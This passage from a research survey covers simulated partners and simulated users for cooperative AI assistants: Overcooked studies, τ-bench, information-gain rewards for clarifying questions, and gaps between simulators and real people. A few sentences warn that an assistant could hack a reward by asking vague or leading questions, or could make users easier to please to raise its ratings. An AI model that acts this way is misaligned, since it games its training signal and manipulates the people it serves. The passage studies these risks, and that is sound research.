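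In Distant Tomato, participants commonly agreed that HSP was the best partner, although it had the lowest score of the four methods. Averaged over the two starting positions, HSP scored 319, while FCP scored highest with 336. HSP was the only assistant that ever added a tomato to a pot with tomatoes already in it, which it did 1.4 times per game on average. The differences in score are small compared with the variation between games. The participants' ranking also came from free play, when they could cook what they liked, whereas the scores came from games in which they had instructions to score highly. Yu and colleagues treat human feedback as the more fundamental measure, because a player with her own preferences may not be trying to maximise the score.

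### What later work has added

Researchers still use hidden rewards over events. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) trains 12 partners with preferences about logistics, cooking or fetching ingredients. It adds these preferences to the team's score, so every partner is still rewarded for finishing the soup.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) changed how the assistant adapts. They train each partner with a hidden reward alongside a teammate that learns the best response to that partner. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then learns to predict the teammate's next action from records of the pair's earlier games. With a new partner, the transformer starts with an empty record and adds each game to it, without retraining. They report that it outperformed HSP and that people preferred it. But the simulated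 test partners came from the same family of event rewards as the training partners, so the tests cover new combinations of the listed events rather than new kinds of preference.

Language models already play the user in tests of other language models, and they can also propose the preferences. In *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model describes different styles of play in words and then writes a program for each. Assistants trained with these programs were then tested with scripted partners they had never seen. In Overcooked, assistants trained with self-play or FCP scored zero with their worst partner. Most of their practice partners had fetched onions, so they had never learned to do it. PopGen assistants averaged 31 with their worst partner, but the standard deviation over five runs was 45, so some runs still did badly.

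Teiletche and colleagues also had the language model write reward functions for the same styles of play, and trained partners on them. In Overcooked, these partners followed their descriptions in 41% of games, compared with 63% for the partners written as programs. A designer can therefore think of the right preference and still get a simulated partner that doesn't act on it. The study had no human participants.

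Other researchers vary the kitchen. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains a single self-play agent in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens, and reports that it scored better with people than agents from population training did. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a population across many kitchens and then training an assistant against that population. In their study, 73 people played in two kitchens that the assistant had not seen in training. They scored higher with it than with any of five other assistants, and rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. However, both kitchens offer only onion soup, every practice partner was trained to maximize the score, and the study did not compare the assistant with HSP. The result is good evidence that the assistant copes with unfamiliar people and kitchens, but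 it does not show how the assistant would work with a player who had a different preference, such as using tomatoes.

### When the human compares team behaviours

In all these methods the assistant knows the reward. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the assistance game in which it does not, called the Human-AI preference-based cooperation game. The assistant learns a reward function from the human's comparisons of short clips, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, but here the human also appears in the clips, so her answers depend on what both players do.

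The human's flexibility is the number of strategies she is willing to carry out herself. The assistant's access to her policy is $Q/N$, where $N$ is the number of training episodes and $Q$ is the number in which it can observe what she would do. In the remaining episodes it has to imagine her part, which can make comparisons between clips misleading. If the assistant brings a bowl at the right moment but the imagined human wanders off, the real human may reject the clip, and the assistant may learn that bringing the bowl was a mistake.

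Bhambri and colleagues tested three existing algorithms on simulated highway driving and on robots whose joints were divided between the assistant and a simulated human. All three did best when the human had one acceptable strategy and the assistant could observe it throughout training. Bhambri and colleagues treat this case as a loose upper bound because the assistant has to learn only the reward and its own policy. Returns fell when the human had three strategies, especially for a robot that could move well only if the assistant and human cooperated. They fell much further when the assistant had no access to the human's strategy and filled in the human's part with random actions. When the assistant lost access partway through training, performance dropped immediately.

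A more flexible human is harder to work with here because the simulated human picked one of her three strategies at random in each episode, and the assistant had to fit them all. If she were willing to go along with whichever strategy the assistant chose, the assistant would need to fit only one, and flexibility could make the problem easier. Bhambri and colleagues mention this alternative but don't test it. The losses from missing access also depend on the random actions. The researchers expect a learned model of the human to be a natural next step.

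They also had 20 people make soup with a helper in a modified Overcooked. When participants could choose how to work, only six adapted to the helper by taking the bowl it passed them, and two of those six finished the task. The ten who took a bowl from their own dispenser all finished. When participants followed a strategy fixed in advance, everyone finished, in 46 seconds on average instead of 93, and with less frustration. This suggests that adapting to an assistant takes effort, and that a method shouldn't count on people to do it. But a fixed strategy also spares people the work of deciding, so the study doesn't show that they would have chosen it.

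### Separating the score from what people prefer

People may like an assistant because it scores well or because of how it behaves, and most studies can't tell these apart. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tried to do so with a partner whose behaviour people can set. During training, the partner earns the team's reward plus a bonus or penalty $\omega_k$ each time it performs behaviour $k$:

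$$r' = R + \sum_k \omega_k\,\psi_k$$

where $\psi_k$ is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The behaviours are delivering dishes, putting onions in the pot and plating soup. The weights change at random from episode to episode, and the partner can see them, so it learns a different way of playing for each setting. A person can later choose "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage".

In a first experiment, 59 people played with this partner, whose weights were all set to zero, and with a self-play partner. This partner scored higher than the self-play partner in four of five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. From this experiment alone, score would seem to be a good proxy for preference.

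In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the partner. They could choose the settings of one version, could see but not change those of another, and could not see those of the third. After each round, they rated the partner on a 21-point scale. McDonald and Gonzalez then estimated how much each factor changed the ratings, holding the others, including the score, constant.

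| Factor | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing fixed settings, compared with hidden ones | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Choosing the settings, compared with hidden ones | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Being able to choose the settings raised the ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment by slightly more than an extra dish did. Just seeing the settings made the partner more predictable but didn't significantly affect the other two ratings, so people valued control for reasons besides the information it gave them. The analysis adjusts for score statistically, because the experiment didn't force the three versions to score equally.

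Participants earned a bonus for each dish, yet in several kitchens they chose settings that did not score highest. In three of these kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people gave up points for a more predictable partner. Participants may instead not have known which settings were best, because each had only three rounds to try the nine combinations before the final choice.

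Most players still care about the score. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 48 of 66 people made the highest-scoring of three assistants their first choice. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that people tend to prefer teammates with whom they score more, but the correlation is weaker than one might expect. It also cites a 2021 study in which higher scores were not associated with higher ratings.

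A high score doesn't establish that the assistant did what its partner wanted, though a low one is a useful warning. The risk is greatest when engineers use the same score for training and testing, because the test then can't reveal what the score omits. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) points out that the score is usually both the training signal and the main measure of cooperation. Researchers can check the score by asking people about the assistant. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier studies mostly measured reward, so it introduced a platform for collecting people's judgements. On it, 130 participants judged whether they understood the assistant's intentions, how much it contributed and how well the team worked. The answers are most informative if people are free to play as they like, since instructions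 to maximise the score give everyone the same objective.

### Preferences that nobody simulated

An assistant can prepare only for the kinds of preference that appear in its training, just as the assistant in an assistance game can't learn a θ outside its prior. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events takes knowledge of the game. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for zero-shot coordination, also builds its test partners from event rewards, and notes that these partners may not fully represent those an assistant will meet. If the training and test partners are built from similar lists of events, the tests won't show whether the assistant can handle a preference missing from both.

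McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment shows how much this training depends on which behaviours are adjustable. Their partner did better than self-play in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where one chef passes supplies and the other does all the cooking and serving. All three adjustable behaviours belong to the second chef, so changing their weights added no variety to what the first chef did.

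Other ways of generating partners also have limits. PopGen uses a language model to select play styles that a real player would plausibly adopt, so it may exclude unusual but sincere preferences. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) bases its partners on the limits of human perception and movement. These partners behave roughly like real players but don't reproduce all the variation among real players.

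Some preferences emerge only when people play. In early trials, players were uncomfortable when the assistant moved much faster than they did, because it left them little to contribute. None of the events on Yu and colleagues' list could represent this preference, so they manually slowed the assistant by adding seven idle steps before each of its moves.

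## Language-model agents given incomplete instructions

Engineers also use simulated partners to train agents built on language models. The partner is usually a second language model that plays a person in conversation. For example, the agent might work for a shop and have tools for looking up and changing orders. The simulated customer tells it only part of what she wants in her first message.

### A simulated user who knows the whole goal

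τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for such agents, has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) sets out how it works. The language model that plays the customer receives written instructions with specific objectives, such as returning a delivered order. The agent doesn't see these instructions. It has to find out what it needs by talking to the customer, follow the company's policies, and use its tools to read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain all the information the customer asked for. The task counts as a success only if both checks succeed.

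*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) represents such a task as $(g, s_0, V)$, where $g$ is the user's goal, $s_0$ is the starting state of the database and $V$ is a program that checks the final state. To train an agent, an engineer lets it attempt the task many times and uses the result of $V$ as the reward.

No program can check an essay in this way, so other language models judge the results of open-ended tasks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a real conversation and summarises what the user was trying to achieve, such as making a text more concise. A simulated user receives this summary, but the assistant sees only the conversation so far. Two judging models, which also see the summary, score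 the finished conversation from 0 to 10.

This is close to an assistance game. The goal $g$ takes the place of θ, and only the user knows it, just as only the human could see the house plan in the AssistanceZero experiments. But the simulated user is part of the environment and doesn't choose her words to teach the assistant. The designers also have to write $g$ in full before the conversation starts, because the checker or judge needs it. Training therefore covers only the mildest kind of unspecified objective, in which only some details are missing.

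### Scoring a reply or a conversation

Engineers often train language models on judgements of single replies, which discourages questions. In the kitchen example, the right soup earns 10 and the human wants onion with probability 0.7, so making onion soup earns 7 on average. If the engineer scores only the next reply, asking which soup the human wants earns 0 because it produces no soup. The assistant therefore never asks, even if the human would be happy to answer. If the engineer scores the whole conversation and asking carries no penalty, asking earns 10 because the assistant then always makes the right soup.

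CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, uses a user simulator to play out several ways the conversation could continue after each reply, and scores the reply by how those conversations turn out. The score depends on how the simulated user answers. If the simulated user always answers questions fully, the method overestimates the value of asking a question when a real person would answer only half of it.

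Scoring whole conversations makes it harder to tell which turn helped. GRPO, the algorithm that Suh and colleagues use, has the assistant attempt the same task several times and gives every turn of attempt $i$ the same credit:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for the attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts. If two of four attempts succeed, with a reward of 1, then μ and σ are both 0.5 and every turn in a successful attempt gets a credit of +1. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that asking for a missing date then gets the same credit as repeating a failed search.

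One solution is to train a critic, a second model that scores each turn. In SWEET-RL (2025), the critic sees information during training that the assistant doesn't have. Bao and colleagues avoid a critic with a method they call STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes a short note, hidden from the user, of what the task needs from her, what is still missing and what it has tried. The program then finds turns from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation, and compares how those attempts ended. If attempt $i$ lasts $T_i$ turns, the extra credit for turn $t$ is

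$$\frac{G_{i,t} - \bar G}{\sigma}, \qquad G_{i,t} = \gamma^{\,T_i - t} R_i$$

where $\bar G$ is the average of $G$ over the matching turns. Suppose that in three attempts at booking a table, the agent knows the restaurant and the number of guests but not the date. In one attempt it asks for the date and succeeds two turns later. In the other two it guesses and fails. With γ = 0.95, the values of $G$ are 0.90, 0 and 0, and with σ = 0.5 the question earns +1.2 and each guess −0.6. The discount also works as a small charge for questions, since every extra turn before a success lowers $G$ by 5%.

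### What a question is worth

An engineer can also reward the question directly, by how much the answer reveals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, start from the expected information gain of a question $Q$:

$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[\,H(G \mid x) - H(G \mid x, Q, A)\,\bigr]$$

$G$ is the user's goal, $x$ is the conversation so far, $A$ is her answer and $H$ is entropy. In the kitchen example, the entropy before the question is $-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3$, or 0.88 bits. A truthful answer to "Onion or tomato?" reduces it to zero, so the information gain is 0.88 bits.

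The human's answer adds 3 to the expected reward, as seeing her fetch an ingredient did, so the assistant should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than 3. Waiting for her to say what she wanted was equally informative but reduced the reward by 4, which was more than the information added. The table compares this question with three others when the penalty for asking is 1.

| Question | Information gain | Value of the answer | Ask at a cost of 1? |
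|---|---|---|---|
| Onion or tomato? (onion has probability 0.7) | 0.88 bits | 3 | Yes |
| Onion or tomato? (onion has probability 0.95) | 0.29 bits | 0.5 | No |
| White bowl or blue? (equally likely, and the right one earns 0.2) | 1 bit | 0.1 | No |
| What did you eat yesterday? | 0.08 bits | 0 | No |

The question about the bowl has the highest information gain but is hardly worth asking, because the assistant makes onion soup whatever she answers. In the last row, her answer moves the probability of onion from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.6.

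Calculating the expected gain would mean averaging over every possible goal and answer, so Deng and colleagues use a simpler reward during training. They write out the true goal $G^*$ as a text of $L$ tokens and measure how much more probable the exchange makes it:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\bigr]$$

If the human wants tomato soup, the probability of tomato soup rises from 0.3 to 1 and the bracketed term is 1.74 bits. If she wants onion soup, the term is 0.51 bits. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.88 bits. Not asking leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it scores 0.

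If the simulated user reveals her goal in reply to any question, the assistant can hack this reward by asking vague questions. Deng and colleagues therefore train with a strict simulator that gives task information only in reply to a specific, relevant question.

The "clarifier" is a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained to step in with a question after the agent uses a tool. Its training data came from the retail tasks of τ-bench, so the airline tasks tested whether the skill carried over. The table shows the share of tasks solved and how often the clarifier stepped in.

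| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a judge of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

With the clarifier, the agent solved about two more shop tasks and one or two more airline tasks than without it, which is weak evidence of higher success. The average improvement across five different agents was 3.7%. The drop in interventions is more convincing, since training reduced them by more than two thirds and the agent solved no fewer tasks.

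Information gain still doesn't account for the user's time. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each question, on the same scale as the reward for the task. With a penalty of 1, an assistant trained on the outcome of the conversation would learn the last column of the first table. But the engineer has to know how much a question bothers this person compared with getting the wrong soup. The right penalty might be 5 for someone in a meeting and 0.1 for someone standing at the stove, so it is one more unknown part of the human's objective. If the engineer sets it too high, the assistant goes back to guessing.

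### Removing information from long tasks

Questions cost more when an agent works on its own for a long time, because each one interrupts a person who is doing something else. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built a test for this case. They took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use a variety of software tools, SWE-Bench Pro, in which they repair code, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. They then removed information in three steps:

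1. A language model marks pieces of the instructions that could be taken out. A piece may concern the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or the context. The model scores how much the task depends on the piece and how easily an agent could guess it, and gives priority to pieces that are important and hard to guess.
2. The model deletes one or two pieces. In a payroll task, for example, it removes the instruction to calculate each employee's earnings but leaves the names of the files and the column headings.
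3. Agents attempt the altered task several times, and the results determine its class.

Pu and colleagues delete information from a task's instructions and classify each deletion by the outcomes of agents' attempts. The deletion is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if some attempts succeed but the attempts end in different states, and "benign" if all of them reach the same successful result, because the agents could work out what was missing. Sometimes a deletion produces a different task. An agent told to find all users, instead of all users aged 18 to 34, can do exactly that and still fail the original check. Pu and colleagues use a judging model to find and discard these cases.

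This left 285 altered tasks. In one condition, the agent could ask questions of a simulated user, who knew the deleted pieces and answered only questions about them. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark | Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with questions | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
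| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
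| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

In TheAgentCompany, the five models' average score fell from 66% to 30% when instructions were incomplete, and rose to only 37% when the models could ask questions. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores measure the size of the problem at the start of 2026 rather than its current size.

The fall from 100% is partly due to selection, since Pu and colleagues kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that three of these models had already solved, and a second try would sometimes fail. This effect is probably small, because the models still solved at least 90% of benign tasks, where the missing information hardly mattered. On outcome-critical tasks in MCP-Atlas, they solved 8% to 14% without questions and 52% to 76% with them. The rates without questions are low partly by definition, because the researchers chose these tasks for the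 failures they caused, but that choice didn't determine how much questions would help.

The models could ask unlimited questions but still mostly fell short of their original scores. A judging model found that the most common fault was how they asked, often combining several questions into one. It also judged that GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything, and that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%.

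To test whether agents consider the burden their questions place on the user, Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. When told she was sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its partial-progress score rose by 25.6 points. When told she was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and the score rose by 16.7 points. The gain was therefore about 0.13 points per question for the first 124 questions and about 0.06 for the next 142. Whether those later questions were worth asking depends on how much the user's time is worth, which Pu and colleagues don't specify.

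### When part of the answer is lost

The simulated user in these tests answers a relevant question fully. Bao and colleagues studied what happens when the agent receives only part of the answer. They left the simulator unchanged, but each sentence of its replies had up to a 40% chance of being replaced by a marker indicating that it was inaudible. They tested two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, on shop tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on booking tasks from the ToolWOZ benchmark.

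When user replies were masked at 40%, the scores of a 4B agent trained with unmasked replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on τ²-bench and from 85.5% to 74.6% on ToolWOZ. Agents trained on masked replies with GRPO did no better under the same masking, scoring 39.2% on τ²-bench and 74.8% on ToolWOZ.

The agents could ask questions, but they couldn't tell which missing detail mattered. A prompt that made the agent ask five times as often after a masked reply changed its success rate by less than two points. Bao and colleagues then replayed 150 points in ToolWOZ conversations where masking appeared to have removed a detail that the task needed. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat it, made at that point, recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking whenever anything was inaudible recovered only 12%.

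With 40% masking on ToolWOZ, STAGPO brought the smaller model to 76.8%, compared with 72.0% for GRPO, and the larger one to 81.5%, compared with 74.8%. However, results varied between runs, by 6.1 points across three runs of one configuration, and the larger model's result comes from a single run. On τ²-bench, STAGPO's lead over the best alternative with the larger model was only one point. The masking also marks where information is missing, which a person who forgets to mention a date would not do.

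### Simulated users and real people

*Lost in Simulation* is one of several 2026 papers that question whether simulated users can stand in for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative, giving more information at the start and objecting less often when something went wrong. The paper finds that such differences can change how often the agent succeeds. Simulators also often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

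Suh and colleagues measured how the choice of user simulator affects training. They trained copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators and kept everything else the same. The usual simulator is a language model prompted to play a user. Another is a model fine-tuned on what real users typed in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Then 283 people each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the help of two unnamed assistants. At every turn they saw both replies side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns.

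| Comparison | How often people chose the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same simulator played the user, but people noticed no improvement. On a separate benchmark of real user requests, using a larger and newer model for the role-playing didn't help significantly, while using a larger fine-tuned simulator did. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage there was greatest in creative writing, and it had no clear advantage in mathematics or coding, where most tasks have a correct answer.

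Real users can be difficult without changing what they want. For each task, Sharma and colleagues searched for the most troublesome user behaviour that still kept to the user's goal and gave the agent everything it needed. On the shop tasks of τ-bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 59% of attempts with an ordinary simulated user and 38% with a difficult one. Its chance of succeeding four times in a row on the same task fell from 32% to 10%. For Kimi K2.6, that chance fell from 32% to zero. Because the search targeted the worst case, and language models judged whether the difficult users were still plausible, these figures don't show how agents do with a typical difficult customer. They do show that an agent can score well with a cooperative simulated user and still fail often with a difficult one.

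Simulators can also be brought closer to people by having them report how satisfied they are. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private assessment of the assistant before each message, including a rating from 1 to 5. Nobody had recorded what the real users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the assessments for the training data. They then compared the simulators' ratings with those that people had given in 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40 for simulators of three sizes, against 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. The difference wasn't significant at the largest size. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in people's rankings.

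When Naous and colleagues used these ratings as the reward for training a small assistant, the share of requirements it met on a benchmark of user requests rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with the same simulator and an outside judge gave 41.1%, and training with a prompted simulator's own ratings gave 40.5%. These differences are about the size of the noise, so the clear benefit is that dropping the outside judge saved more than half the computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded this test, and no people tried the assistants. Carroll and colleagues warned that an assistant can raise a real-time reward by making the user easier to please, and a rating at every turn is a reward of this kind.

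### People who have no complete goal to reveal

Success in τ-bench or in the tests of Pu and colleagues shows that an agent can recover details that somebody has written down. This is useful when the details exist, as when a customer returning a pair of shoes has an order number but hasn't mentioned it. But someone choosing her first pair of running shoes may have no answer when the agent asks what kind of sole she wants.

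*AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents with a simulated shopper who may not mention her size until the agent asks, and who may give up some of her preferences if no shoe meets them all. She may also learn from the agent that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates, and then realise that she wants one. This is more realistic, but to score the conversation the designers still have to decide what she will want when she hears about the plate. A real shopper's wish might depend on how the agent described it.

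Information gain can't distinguish discovering a preference from creating one. Suppose a human has no preference between onion and tomato soup, and the assistant asks, "Onion, as usual?" She says yes. If the engineer records onion as her goal, the exchange earns a positive reward for making that goal more probable, although she had no preference to discover. An assistant trained on such records could learn to ask leading questions. The summaries in Suh and colleagues' set-up carry a similar risk because a model writes them after reading the conversation. A wish that a real user formed halfway through can become part of a goal that the simulated user has from the start.

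Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that most agents assume an expert user who knows what she wants and only has to be asked. In their benchmark, CoShop, the simulated shopper can't state a preference about some features until the agent has used examples or explanations to teach her enough to form one. None of the five frontier models they tested recommended the right items more than 56% of the time, even after five turns of conversation. The models could find suitable items, but they did little to help the shopper learn what she wanted. CoShop still needs a right answer to measure accuracy, so its shopper resembles the film viewer who had yet to discover that she liked thrillers. The benchmark doesn't cover a person whose taste could develop in several directions, all of which she would be happy with.

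The best evidence about people without a complete goal comes from tests in which they judge the replies themselves, because they can still prefer one draft to another. The 283 participants in the writing study judged replies at every turn. But before they began, they had chosen a topic from a list and answered questions such as who would read the text, so they had already settled some of what a real user might still be working out.
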